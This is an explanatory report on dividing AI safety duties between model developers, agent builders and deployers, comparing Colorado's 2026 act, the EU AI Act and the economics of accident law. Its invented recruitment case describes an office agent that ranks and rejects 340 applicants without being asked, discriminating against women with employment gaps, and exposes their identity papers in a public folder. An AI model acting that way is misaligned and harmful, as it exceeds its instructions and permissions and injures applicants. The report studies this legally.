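# Dividing safety duties between developers and deployers of general-purpose AI agents

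## The companies behind a general-purpose agent

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) commonly divide responsibility for safety between the company that develops a system and the company that uses it. Broadly, the developer is responsible for how it makes and describes the system, and the user is responsible for how it uses the system. Colorado and the European Union have both passed laws of this kind.

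Dividing safety duties between developer and deployer suits software with a single job. When a bank buys a program that scores loan applications, buyer and seller both know what the program is for, and they have often worked on it together. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that in such cases both companies know or can foresee the possible harms.

A general-purpose model, also called a foundation model, is an AI model that can do many kinds of task and that other companies build into many products. Since 2024, a growing number of those products have been agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over several steps by using tools and taking actions, such as sending email or editing a database. Nobody lists in advance everything such an agent will do. People disagree about whether the old division of duties still works for these agents, and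 answering that question requires some knowledge of what an agent consists of and who supplies each part.

### What turns a model into an agent

By itself, a language model takes in text and produces text. It can draft a rejection letter but cannot send it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the other parts of an agent. Ordinary-language instructions set the agent's role and the limits of its behaviour. Memory holds information from earlier sessions or from company records. Tools let the agent act on other software, for example to search the web, write to a file or make a payment. Permissions determine what the agent may do with each tool, such as whether it may only read a folder or may also change and share its contents. A careful builder also adds filters, a log, and points at which a person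 must approve the next action.

The parts work in a loop. A person states a goal, and the model writes a plan and requests a tool, such as a mailbox search. Ordinary software runs the search and returns the results to the model as more text, and the model picks the next step. The loop continues until the model signals that the task is finished or a limit stops it.

Two agents built on the same model can therefore behave very differently. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space (what it can do) from its autonomy (how freely it decides what to do next). The action-space depends on the agent's tools and permissions. Autonomy depends on the agent's instructions and on how often a person has to approve something. A detailed procedure, for example, leaves less room than "use your judgement". An agent that can use a whole computer with a browser has a very large action-space, because it can click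 and type wherever a human employee could.

In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between goal autonomy, the choice of what to pursue, and solution autonomy, the choice of how to pursue it. The human user keeps goal autonomy and hands solution autonomy to the agent. Much of the legal trouble comes from solution autonomy, because a lawful goal can be pursued by unlawful means.

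The model in a general-purpose agent usually comes from one of very few companies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) catalogued thirty prominent agents as of the end of 2025 and found that nearly all relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Apart from those three companies, only Chinese developers ran their own models. Tools often come from outside too. Twenty of the thirty agents supported the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting an agent to other companies' software.

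The remaining parts tend to come from more than one company. The builder writes the product's standing instructions, and the customer adds each day's task. Memory fills up with the customer's records. The builder decides which permissions exist and sets their defaults, and the customer's staff grant them by connecting mail and file accounts.

HubSpot's Breeze, one of the products Staufer and colleagues examined in detail, shows how much the customer can contribute. HubSpot supplies templates and connections on top of OpenAI's models. The business customer fills in the templates, sets the events that start the agent and decides whether the agent must ask before it acts. The agent asks by default, but one that starts automatically when a record changes can run in the background without approval.

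### Four roles

This report distinguishes four main parties. The *model developer* trains the general-purpose model and offers it to others. The *agent builder* adds instructions, tools, memory and permissions and supplies the result as an agent. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the agent in its own work and under its own authority. The *affected person* is someone outside these companies, such as a job applicant, tenant or patient, whom the agent's actions benefit or harm.

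A company can hold several of these roles at once. OpenAI both trains the model inside ChatGPT Agent and builds the agent around it, and if its staff use the product for company work, OpenAI is also the deployer. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* uses the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for which Anthropic supplies the model and the application while users control how they configure it. A hospital that rents a model and builds an agent for its own wards is both agent builder and deployer. A role can also be split between companies. With a product such as Breeze, the platform does half of the building and the customer does the other half, usually without thinking of itself as a builder.

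Four roles are enough to compare the main rules, but some sources distinguish more. IMDA separates platform providers from the companies that build applications on those platforms, and treats tool suppliers as their own group. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, separates fine-tuners, who train an existing model further, from integrators, who build it into a product. These distinctions can matter a good deal in a particular dispute, especially for tool suppliers. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that a company that only supplies a tool is neither a model provider nor a system provider under the EU AI Act, so its part in managing risk depends mostly on contracts.

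### Two legal words for three companies

US state laws usually use the terms "developer" and "deployer". The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, passed in 2026, applies to "covered ADMT", meaning automated decision-making technology that materially influences a consequential decision, such as one about a job. A deployer is a business that deploys such technology. Developers include sellers of the technology, makers of components for it, and companies that modify other technology so that it becomes covered. The model developer and the agent builder can both be developers under the bill, depending largely on how each marketed its product.

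The EU AI Act uses the terms "provider" and "deployer". A provider develops a model or system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The Act has no legal category for "AI agent". According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and also counts as an AI system, so two sets of rules apply to it. One set applies to the model's provider and the other to the system's provider. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, an industry guide, warns companies that the model provider's compliance work does not cover the agent they build on the model.

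| Role | Colorado's 2026 act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Developer, if its model meets the test for a covered component or product | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
| Agent builder | Developer, if its agent meets the test for covered ADMT | Provider of an AI system |
| Deployer | Deployer, if it uses covered ADMT | Deployer |
| Affected person | Consumer, a term that includes job applicants | Affected person |

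Neither Colorado law nor the EU AI Act has a separate term for the company that builds the agent. The closest is the EU Act's "downstream provider", which describes a company that builds on a model but still classes it as a provider. Reed and colleagues find the European usage unhelpful for this reason. They call the company in the middle the "deployer" and the organisation at the end of the chain the "user". The same agent builder may therefore be a "developer" under Colorado law, a "provider" under the EU Act and a "deployer" in Reed and colleagues' article.

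When "developer" covers both the company that trained the model and the company that gave it access to a mailbox, a rule addressed to "the developer" does not settle which of them has to act. One company can also hold more than one role. *EU AI Act defining key roles in the value chain*, a guide by the law firm Shoosmiths, notes that an organisation that modifies an AI system and then uses it can be provider and deployer at the same time.

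### Safety duties and liability

A *safety duty* is something the law requires a party to do before or during use, whether or not harm follows. *Liability* is the obligation to pay for harm that has happened. A landlord who fails to install a required smoke alarm breaks a safety duty immediately, even if there is never a fire. The landlord becomes liable only if a fire occurs and someone suffers a loss from it.

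AI law often puts companies' obligations and compensation for harm in different statutes. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the EU's AI Act assigns obligations to companies along the supply chain, while the revised Product Liability Directive deals with compensation. The directive extends strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) to the makers of defective software and components. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the AI Act gives individuals no right to sue for a breach. Someone harmed by an agent can complain to a regulator under the Act, but must seek compensation under another law.

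Colorado's act requires developers to give deployers certain information and deployers to give consumers certain notices. Only the state's attorney general can enforce those requirements. The act also covers discrimination suits under other state laws, in which the court divides fault between developer and deployer according to each one's share, as Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* explains.

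Duty and liability should be kept apart, because the company that pays for a harm is not always the one that had a duty to prevent it, and a company that has done all its paperwork may still owe damages. Strict liability can apply even to a manufacturer that was careful. A careless manufacturer may also never pay, because no victim can trace the injury back to it. A legislature may have good reason to place the duty on the company best able to prevent a harm and the liability on a company that victims can find more easily.

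### The recruitment case

The following case is invented, and its facts are simple enough to run under any of the rules.

A model developer sells access to its general-purpose model over the internet. An agent builder buys that access and sells an office assistant that runs on the model, advertising it for correspondence, scheduling and paperwork. Neither company mentions recruitment in its sales material or contracts. A staffing firm with clients in Colorado and the EU subscribes, connects the assistant to its mailbox and shared drive, and keeps the default settings. It is early 2028, by which time the duties in Colorado's act and the EU's strictest rules for recruitment systems are due to apply. One evening a manager tells the assistant to fill six warehouse vacancies by the end of the week, then goes home.

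The assistant finds 400 applications in the mailbox. Nobody has asked it to rank them, but ranking is an obvious way to reach the goal. It scores every applicant, marks them down for gaps in employment, and sends rejections to the lowest 340. Women in this pool have more gaps than men, mostly from years spent looking after children, and the assistant rejects them at a markedly higher rate. This is harm A. To give the firm's clients a convenient place to look at candidates, the assistant also copies all the applicants' files, with home addresses and scans of identity papers, to a folder that anyone on the internet can open. This is harm B.

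The set-up is plausible. Of the thirty agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued, eleven were advertised for automating business functions such as human resources, sales and support. Companies also sell agents specifically for hiring. IMDA describes how X0PA, a recruitment software company, keeps a person in charge of shortlisting and final selection, and trains its customers to expect mistakes about unusual careers. X0PA can do this because it knows that its customers are hiring, whereas the builder of a general office assistant doesn't know at the time of sale whether a customer will use it for hiring.

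The two harms also differ in how much they depend on the task. For Harm A, marking down a gap in a timeline is harmless in a project report but may be unlawful in a hiring decision. The tendency to do it may come from the model's training, the builder's instructions or old files on the staffing firm's drive. A quick review of the rejections before they went out might have revealed the pattern. Harm B has little to do with recruitment, since an assistant able to publish a folder could just as easily have exposed invoices or medical notes. A narrower permission would have prevented the exposure whatever the task.

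The applicants had no contract with the model developer or the agent builder, and most will not know that either company exists. The model developer could have tested its model for hiring bias, though it sold no hiring product. The agent builder could have made the assistant ask before it sent hundreds of letters or made a folder public. Only the staffing firm knew the task was recruitment, and it could have given a narrower instruction, granted less access or had somebody check the work. Which of these steps should the law have required, and from which company?

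## The argument for dividing safety duties

The usual answer is to make each company responsible for the precautions it is well placed to take. Product-safety law broadly works this way. The maker of a power lawn mower decides whether the blade has a guard, tests the machine before sale and writes the instructions. The owner decides how carefully to mow. The EU took the same approach to AI. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that lawmakers modelled the AI Act's pre-market checks on existing product-safety legislation. They also point out that the Act tacitly assumes systems with clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and distinct roles for the companies involved, assumptions that a lawn mower fits easily.

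The more general argument comes from the economics of accidents, which looks for the arrangement that minimizes the combined cost of accidents and precautions. It supports dividing duties only under certain conditions, and the dispute about agents is largely about whether those conditions hold.

### One careful party or two

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi asked who could have prevented an accident most cheaply. Before the 1960s, according to a later reassessment of the book, economists thought the only relevant question about accidents was how best to compensate the victims. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), in an encyclopedia entry on liability rules, trace Calabresi's answer to the idea that if everyone concerned could negotiate at no cost, the party able to prevent the accident most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider", would end up doing so. People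 who may one day collide on a road cannot negotiate beforehand, so courts should place the loss on the cheapest cost avoider, who then has a reason to take care.

In the recruitment case, the staffing firm and the agent builder could divide the precautions by contract. But two companies bargaining alone may settle on whatever is cheapest for the two of them and leave the applicants with the risk, so proponents of dividing duties favor legal duties as well as contracts.

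Calabresi's rule picks out a single party. As Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, observes, it assumes that one party's precaution is enough by itself to prevent the accident, so that anything the other party spends is wasted. Many accidents are different: care by either party lowers the risk, and neither can remove it alone. Shavell's model for these cases adds up three costs:

x + y + p(x, y)h

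Here x is what one party spends on care, y is what the other spends, h is the harm if an accident happens, and p(x, y) is the probability of an accident given both parties' care. The aim is to minimize the sum of x, y and the expected harm, p(x, y)h. Each party should keep spending until another euro of care prevents less than a euro of expected harm. If the best x and the best y are both above zero, a rule that gets only one party to take care is too weak.

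Even where one party's care would be enough, settling duties in advance can stop each party from relying on the other. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) models accidents that either of two parties could prevent, where neither knows the other's costs. Neither can predict which of them a court will later decide could have prevented the accident at lower cost. A party that takes care also reduces the other's expected liability, so each is tempted to rely on the other and both take too little care. A regulator can remove this temptation by fining anyone who breaks a rule of conduct, whether or not an accident follows. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa concede that they are describing an ideal regulator, for example one that industry has not captured.

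### Four premises

The case for dividing duties, then, is that lawmakers can identify the precautions worth taking, assign each one to a company able to take it, and make that company answer for failing to do so. It depends on four premises:

1. The parties can know the relevant uses in advance.
2. Each party knows what its duties require, or someone can tell it.
3. Each party can control its share of the risk.
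4. Injured people can trace the harm to a party that failed in its duty and can pay.

Premise 1 matters because nobody can judge what a precaution is worth without some idea of what might go wrong. The premise does not require anyone to foresee every incident, so it is not refuted by an accident as odd as Shavell's example of a dog that drank nitroglycerin at a mining site and exploded. Shavell also warns that any accident looks very improbable if described in enough detail, so whether a harm seems foreseeable depends heavily on how it is described. "An office assistant exposes private files" is broad enough for any agent builder to foresee, and it covers harm B, the public folder. Harm A, the skewed rejections, is harder to foresee because it depends on the task. Premise 1 is false if much of the serious harm comes from uses that nobody could have named when the duties took effect, and could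 not have been prevented without knowing the use.

Premise 2 concerns information. The owner of a lawn mower can learn most of what he needs to know from the instructions in the box. But Gardhouse and colleagues note that an agent's builder depends on assurances from the model developer, who cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only with a particular set of tools in a particular workplace. The premise would fail if companies regularly lacked facts they needed to carry out their duties and that no other company could supply in time.

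Control is separate from knowledge. In Shavell's formula, premise 3 means that p falls when either party spends more, though not necessarily by the same amount for both. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of a model that reproduces sensitive training data, which the model developer can prevent more reliably than each agent builder could separately. The premise would be false if a company did everything its duty required and the risk hardly changed, or if only some other company could have taken an effective step. For example, a duty to check rejections does little good if the assistant has sent all 340 before anyone at the staffing firm is awake.

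Premise 4, which concerns enforcement, is false if either of two problems is common. The first is that a loss can be hard to trace to one company. Courts have traditionally held a defendant liable only if it was more likely than not the cause of the loss. Shavell points out that a company which expects the probability that it was the cause to stay below 50% has no motive to reduce the risk. If the evidence gave the model developer, the agent builder and the staffing firm each a one-in-three chance of having caused the skewed rejections, none of them would pay. The second problem is that the liable company may have no money, in which case a judgment against it compensates nobody.

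The argument could hold even if premise 4 partly fails, because a regulator can enforce a duty before anyone is hurt. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that neither liability nor regulation reduces risk appropriately by itself, because the regulator knows too little about the risks and the threat of a lawsuit deters less when an injurer may escape suit or be unable to pay. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, also by Shavell, adds administrative cost as a consideration. Public enforcement therefore makes premise 4 less important and premises 1 and 2 more important, because the regulator also has to know what to require.

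### A worked example

Suppose one developer supplies a model to many deployers, and each deployer faces a 2% chance of a 100,000 euro loss if nobody takes precautions. The expected loss is 2,000 euros per deployer, whoever finally bears it. The developer can pay 5,000 euros once to build in a safeguard that halves the risk for every deployer. Each deployer can also pay 600 euros to have its staff review the agent's work, which alone cuts the risk to 0.5%. With both precautions, the risk is 0.25%.

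The table adds the cost of the precautions to the expected losses that remain, in euros, with n standing for the number of deployers.

| Precautions | Total cost | 10 deployers | 1,000 deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2,000n | 20,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Developer's safeguard only | 5,000 + 1,000n | 15,000 | 1,005,000 |
| Deployers' review only | 1,100n | 11,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Both | 5,000 + 850n | 13,500 | 855,000 |

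Once review is in place, the developer's safeguard lowers each deployer's expected loss from 500 euros to 250. The safeguard costs 5,000 euros, so it breaks even at 20 deployers and saves money above that. With 10 deployers, review alone is therefore cheapest, and a duty on the developer would waste money. With 1,000, the cheapest arrangement is for the developer and all the deployers to act.

Review is worthwhile however many deployers there are, because even with the safeguard in place it costs 600 euros per deployer and prevents 750 euros of expected loss. A lawmaker who placed the duty only on the cheapest avoider would choose the deployers if there were fewer than 50 of them and the developer if there were more. With 1,000 deployers, placing it only on the developer would cost 150,000 euros more than requiring both precautions.

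If the figures are even roughly right, a general-purpose model with thousands of business customers is far beyond the 20-deployer mark. This is the economic case for giving the developer some duties, even though it knows less than the deployer about any particular use.

### Getting both companies to act

Even if both precautions are worthwhile, the companies may not take them. A developer that pays for none of the losses gains nothing from the safeguard unless its customers pay more for a safer model. If 1,000 deployers already review the agent's work, the safeguard is worth 250,000 euros to them together but only 250 euros to each. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses such a market, with one model provider and several competing downstream firms. The provider recovers part of the benefit of its safety spending through the fees it negotiates with each firm,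 but it may still spend too little, even though the firms would together be willing to pay for more.

Dividing the compensation bill does not solve the problem either. Suppose the law splits every loss equally between developer and deployer, and there are 1,000 deployers. The developer installs the safeguard, because half the losses it prevents far exceed its cost of 5,000 euros. Each deployer then has an expected bill of 500 euros. Review would reduce that bill to 125 euros but cost 600, so no deployer reviews. The total cost is 1,005,000 euros, compared with 855,000 if every deployer reviewed. Shavell shows more generally that fixed shares of a loss cannot lead two independent injurers to take the right amount of care, since each would have to bear the whole loss to have the right incentive.

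Separate duties of care can lead both developers and deployers to take precautions when fixed shares of liability cannot. Suppose that a company pays nothing if it has done its duty, and pays for the whole loss if it alone has failed. A deployer that skips the 600 euro review then faces an expected bill of 1,000 euros, and a developer that omits the safeguard while all its customers review faces one of 500,000 euros, so both comply. This is probably the best theoretical support for dividing safety duties. However, even when everyone complies, victims bear the remaining expected loss of 250 euros per deployer.

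If lawmakers put safety duties on only one side, the other may do less. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that first brings a general-purpose model to some level of safety and a specialist that then adapts it. A weak minimum standard for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than no standard at all, because the developer cuts its safety spending, knowing that the specialist must make up the shortfall. Suitable standards for both companies raise safety and can leave both better off, because each can count on the other's effort.

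The backfiring effect does not occur in Tsoy's model, where a minimum standard for downstream firms never reduces safety spending, although a very strict one may drive firms to give up the technology. Tsoy attributes the difference partly to Laufer and colleagues' simpler cost formula and partly to their leaving out competition among downstream firms. Both papers are theoretical, so the backfiring effect is best treated as a possibility that depends on the market. The worked example contains a milder version of the same interaction. With 10 deployers, the safeguard is worth installing if there is no review, but not if the law requires review.

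### What the example leaves out

The 0.25% figure assumes that the safeguard halves the risk that remains after review. If the reviewers already catch every error that the safeguard would have stopped, adding it saves nothing, however many deployers there are.

The example also assumes that a court can observe the review. Shavell notes that courts cannot include a precaution in the standard of care if they cannot observe it, such as how often a driver checks the mirror. A log can show that an employee of the staffing firm approved 340 rejection letters, but not that the employee read them. The employee may therefore reduce the 600 euro review to a few clicks without any provable breach. Strict liability handles hidden care better when there is one injurer, who pays for the harm whether or not the court can observe the care taken. With two injurers, the problem of how to share liability returns.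 Agents involve a good deal of both hidden care, which favours strict liability, and shared care, which favours negligence.

Every deployer in the example has the same amount at stake, but real deployers' stakes differ. With the safeguard in place, review lowers the probability of a loss by 0.75 percentage points, so it is worth 600 euros only to a deployer whose possible loss exceeds 80,000 euros. A caterer who uses the assistant to reorder napkins, with 5,000 euros at risk, would spend 600 euros to prevent an expected loss of 37.50 euros. Lawmakers can avoid this waste by requiring review only for dangerous uses, but only if somebody can identify those uses beforehand, which is premise 1.

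Liability is a weaker deterrent when a deployer cannot pay the full damages. A deployer with assets of 10,000 euros cannot lose more than that, so skipping the review exposes it to an expected bill of only 100 euros. Under the duty of care described above, liability makes review worthwhile only for a deployer with more than 60,000 euros in assets. Shavell discusses several remedies, including compulsory insurance, direct regulation and making a second company liable for the first one's failures. The last could mean holding an agent builder liable for a small staffing firm's carelessness, which would help only if the builder had some influence over how the firm used the product.

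Finally, the example assumes that each deployer uses its agent a fixed amount. Shavell (1980) explains in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* that drivers who take due care escape liability, so they ignore the remaining danger to pedestrians when deciding how many miles to drive, and they drive too much. A staffing firm that has met its review duty has the same reason to ignore the remaining risk to applicants when deciding how many vacancies to hand to the assistant. Giving an agent one more task costs very little, so the number of tasks could matter more than the care taken over each.

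## Colorado's rule that duties follow the marketed use

Colorado's first AI statute, Senate Bill 24-205 of 2024, came close to what the economic argument recommends. It would have required both developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, calls it the first comprehensive state AI law to impose such a duty. Developers would also have had to document their systems and report to the state's attorney general, and deployers would have had to run risk-management programmes and assess each system's impact every year.

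None of this took effect. According to DCI Consulting's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*, legislators tried and failed to amend the act in 2025, then postponed its start from February to June 2026 while Governor Jared Polis convened a working group to draft a replacement. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which replaced the old provisions. The requirements it dropped include risk-management programmes, impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The remaining duties are mostly to inform people, and they apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

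A duty of reasonable care can require a company to test for obvious faults, while a duty to provide information only requires it to pass on what it already knows.

### Actual use and marketed use

The Colorado General Assembly defined "covered ADMT" as automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that materially influences a consequential decision. ADMT processes personal data and produces output, such as a score or a ranking, that helps someone make a decision about an individual. A decision is consequential if it affects a person's access to education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services. Output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the result, for instance by ranking or scoring people.

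Whether a product is covered therefore depends on how the customer uses it, regardless of what the seller intended. That use alone triggers the deployer's duties. Under section 1702, the developer's duties apply only if the developer also marketed, advertised, configured, contracted, sold or licensed the product for use in consequential decisions.

The two tests usually give the same result for single-purpose software, such as a program that scores job applications. They can give different results for a general-purpose agent, in which case only the deployer has duties.

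An agent can also become covered by the act in the middle of a task. A tool that a person uses solely to summarize, organize or draft material for human review is not ADMT. The act therefore doesn't cover an assistant that condenses 400 applications for a recruiter to read, until the assistant scores the applicants. The buyer of a scoring program can determine whether the act applies before signing the contract, but the buyer of an office assistant may only find out afterwards, from the log.

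### What developers owe

Section 1702 is essentially a list of documents. The developer must give each deployer:

- a general statement of the product's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses
- the categories of data used in training, as far as the developer knows them
- the known limitations and risks, including when not to use the product
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review
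- whatever else the deployer reasonably needs in order to explain its decisions to people.

The developer must also notify deployers of important updates and keep records for three years.

Section 1702 requires a builder to disclose a tool's limitations only if it knows about them. A builder that checks how its hiring tool treats gaps in employment and finds a problem must disclose it in writing, but one that never checks has no known limitation to disclose. Customers may insist on testing, and skipping it may hurt the builder in a discrimination suit, but section 1702 gives it no reason to test.

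A developer's duties change little if it learns about a use later. The section also applies when a developer becomes aware that customers are using its product to make consequential decisions, but only if that fits the product's intended and contracted uses. If the staffing firm asked the agent builder for help with ranking applicants, the builder would know about the use but would probably still owe the firm no documents. This would be more open to dispute if the contract allowed "any lawful business purpose", since hiring is one.

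### What deployers owe

Before using covered ADMT in a consequential decision, the deployer must tell the person affected, though a prominent standing notice is enough. If the decision goes against that person, the deployer must describe the decision in plain language and explain the technology's role within 30 days. The person can then ask for instructions on correcting wrong personal data, and for a human to review and reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable".

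The definition of human review is fairly demanding. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence, be able to find out the main factors behind the output, and not simply default to it. But the review comes after the decision, and only for people who ask. Section 2's worked example assumed that staff would check the agent's work before it caused a loss, which Colorado does not require.

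As part of its explanation, the deployer must disclose details such as the version of the technology and the sources of the personal data, but only to the extent that the developer has supplied the necessary information.

### Enforcement and liability

The attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to correct a violation that can be corrected. Companies that violate the act knowingly or repeatedly have no right to that grace period. From January 2028, the attorney general must also report each year how many actions the office has filed against developers and how many against deployers. Those figures should give some idea of how the burden is divided between the two groups in practice.

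Section 1707 also applies the marketed-use test to discrimination suits under other Colorado laws. In those suits, a developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the product in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. The deployer remains responsible for its own part in any other use.

The act also limits indemnities, which are contractual promises to cover another party's losses. A clause between a developer and a deployer is void if it shifts liability for one company's own discriminatory acts to the other. This stops a large supplier from using its standard terms to shift that liability to small customers. The protection does not apply when the customer used the product in a way the developer never intended or marketed, provided the developer complied with section 1702. Either company may still buy insurance, and complying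 with the act is no defence under any other law.

How a seller markets its product thus largely determines whether the seller must supply documents, whether it shares liability for discrimination, and whether it can keep an indemnity. A good argument for this rule is that sellers know their own marketing and can predict their obligations from it, and courts can check those obligations against brochures and contracts. But the seller also writes the marketing, and can reduce its obligations by being vague. The test probably catches most products built for hiring, since their sellers generally have to mention hiring to attract customers, but it misses general assistants that end up doing the same work.

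### Three exclusions

Premise 1 of the case for dividing duties was that the parties can know the relevant uses in advance. Three of the act's exclusions show what happens when the parties can't know those uses, or can know them but don't have to admit it.

The first exclusion covers technology that communicates with consumers in ordinary language to give them information or generate content. To be excluded from ADMT, it must not have been marketed, configured or intended for consequential decisions, and it must be subject to a usage policy that prohibits using its content in them. The supplier does not have to enforce the policy or check whether customers obey it. If the exclusion applies, the product cannot be covered ADMT, so the customer is not a deployer either. Job applicants could therefore lose their notice, explanation and human review because of a usage policy they have never seen.

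The wording limits the exclusion's reach. An assistant that moves files and sends rejections does much more than communicate. The first condition also refers to what "a person" intended, and a customer is a person, so an employer that sets up a chatbot to screen applicants should lose the exclusion. An employer that only asked for some vacancies to be filled could claim that it neither configured the assistant to screen applicants nor intended it to do so. A court might well reply that filling a vacancy always means choosing somebody. Still, the exclusion is most useful to companies in cases nobody planned.

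The second exclusion protects the makers of components. A model developer does not count as a developer if somebody builds its model into covered ADMT without its "actual knowledge". Elsewhere in the act, the legislature chose a stricter standard, under which an update is "material" if the developer knows *or reasonably should know* that it is likely to affect the product's performance. A model developer with thousands of business customers can be practically certain that some of them use its model to screen job applicants, even if it doesn't know which ones. It can therefore foresee that category of use, which is all premise 1 requires, but the act counts it as a developer only if it knows about the particular product.

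The attorney general published the first draft of the implementing rules in August 2026. To improve the flow of information through the supply chain, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) proposed duties for "midstream developers", companies that build covered ADMT into their own covered products. For example, a company that builds an application on other companies' foundation models would have to obtain the upstream developers' documents as far as possible, and pass them on to customers if it sold the application for consequential decisions. This would help where the documents exist, but a developer that sells its model for no particular purpose doesn't have to provide any, so the midstream developer may have nothing to pass on.

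### An employer that builds its own agent

The third exclusion is for companies that develop ADMT for internal purposes and do not make it available to anyone else for consequential decisions. For example, an employer might rent access to a general-purpose model, write instructions for screening applicants, connect the model to its mailbox and use the resulting system to hire its own staff. The employer is not a developer under the act, even though it has developed a hiring system in the ordinary sense of the word.

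The model developer is unlikely to owe a developer's duties here. It did not design or market its model as a component for hiring, and it may not know that this employer exists. A lawyer could argue that the employer's use made the model itself covered ADMT, and so made the model developer a developer in name. Even then, it would have no documents to provide because of the marketing condition in section 1702. On the most natural reading, then, nobody owes a developer's duties for this system.

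The employer still has all the duties of a deployer and remains answerable for discrimination. It also knows things that an outside builder would not, since it chose the task and wrote the instructions. But it may lack information about the model, such as the kinds of data it was trained on and the tasks at which it is known to be unreliable. The model developer may publish some of this voluntarily or because another law requires it, but Colorado's act gives the employer no right to it.

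A staffing firm that built such a system and let its clients operate it would fall outside the exclusion and become a developer. If the firm operated the system itself and sent clients only a shortlist, its status is less clear, because the act refers to making *the system* available.

### The attorney general's rules

The act requires the attorney general to adopt rules on explanations and consumer rights by 1 January 2027. The August draft would have required deployers to be able to accurately give the main reasons behind the technology's influence. According to Law Week Colorado's *Colorado AG issues notice of public hearing on AI, chatbots*, the attorney general also asked for comments on the responsibilities of employers who rely on AI run by outside vendors.

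A revised draft followed on 6 October, and a public hearing on 26 October. The most disputed provision dealt with people who look at a score before deciding. The October draft presumed that the output had materially influenced the decision if the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker had reviewed it, and the outcome was consistent with it. The deployer could rebut this presumption, for example with evidence that the decision-maker had independently reviewed other substantial information.

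Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. It applies even when a trained reviewer independently reaches the same conclusion as the software, so an accurate tool triggers it more often than a bad one. That is true, but the employer can rebut the presumption. A rejected applicant has no way of showing how the manager decided, because only the employer has that evidence.

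Crenshaw's objection about data sources is stronger. The October draft required deployers to name the sources of personal data and presumed that they know where a vendor acting for them got its information. That presumption helps applicants only if the deployer can make the vendor disclose its sources. If the law doesn't require the vendor to give the deployer documents, the deployer has to rely on its contract, which may not give it that power.

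Business groups also complained about timing. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that the Chamber asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules, and that other groups at the hearing warned of conflicts with existing laws. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group that filed comments jointly with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, called the rules a positive step, but its counsel Kara Williams testified that many of the rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility.

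The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November, but they were not yet final in early December, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a recruiter's newsletter (Staney, 2026). The adopted version presumes that a score or ranking influenced a decision if the employer reviewed it before or during that decision. A manager who also interviews candidates and studies their work can probably rebut the presumption with evidence of that review, but one who simply hires the top name on the list cannot. When a rejected applicant asks for human review, the employer has 45 days to complete it and may not use AI to help. The marketing condition for developers is part of the statute, so the rules could not have removed it.

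Enforcement might not begin on 1 January 2027. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the AI company xAI sued in April 2026 to challenge the 2024 act. The case has continued after that act's repeal. Staney reports that a court order has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after the judge rules.

### The recruitment case in Colorado

Assume that by early 2028 the act is in force and the attorney general can enforce it. Harm A, the skewed rejections, falls under employment, which is one of the act's domains. The assistant's scores alone decided who received a rejection. No manager was involved, so the presumption about scores that a manager has reviewed isn't needed. Unless the conversational-tool exclusion applies, the assistant was covered ADMT that evening and the staffing firm was its deployer, even though nobody had asked for a ranking.

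The firm may have broken the act before anyone there knew it applied, because it owed the applicants a notice before the assistant scored them, and the manager did not expect any scoring. A cautious firm could keep a standing notice on its website in case an agent makes such a decision, but if every firm did so, applicants would learn very little from the notices.

The firm must then give up to 340 explanations within 30 days, one to each rejected applicant the act protects. A woman might learn from hers that the gap in her work history counted against her. The right to correct data would not help her, because the gap is real and the right does not cover scores. Human review might help, but the firm has 45 days for it and the manager wanted the vacancies filled within the week. No single explanation would show that women had done worse as a group. Showing that would mean comparing the outcomes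 of all 400 applications, which the act does not require anyone to do.

The agent builder sold a product that became covered ADMT, so on a literal reading it is a developer. However, it does not have to provide any documents, because it advertised the assistant for correspondence, scheduling and paperwork. That is very different from marketing it for decisions about jobs, though an applicant's lawyer might argue that job applications are paperwork. For the same reason, the builder would not be liable under section 1707 even if its own standing instructions had caused the assistant to mark applicants down for employment gaps. The model developer is in the same position.

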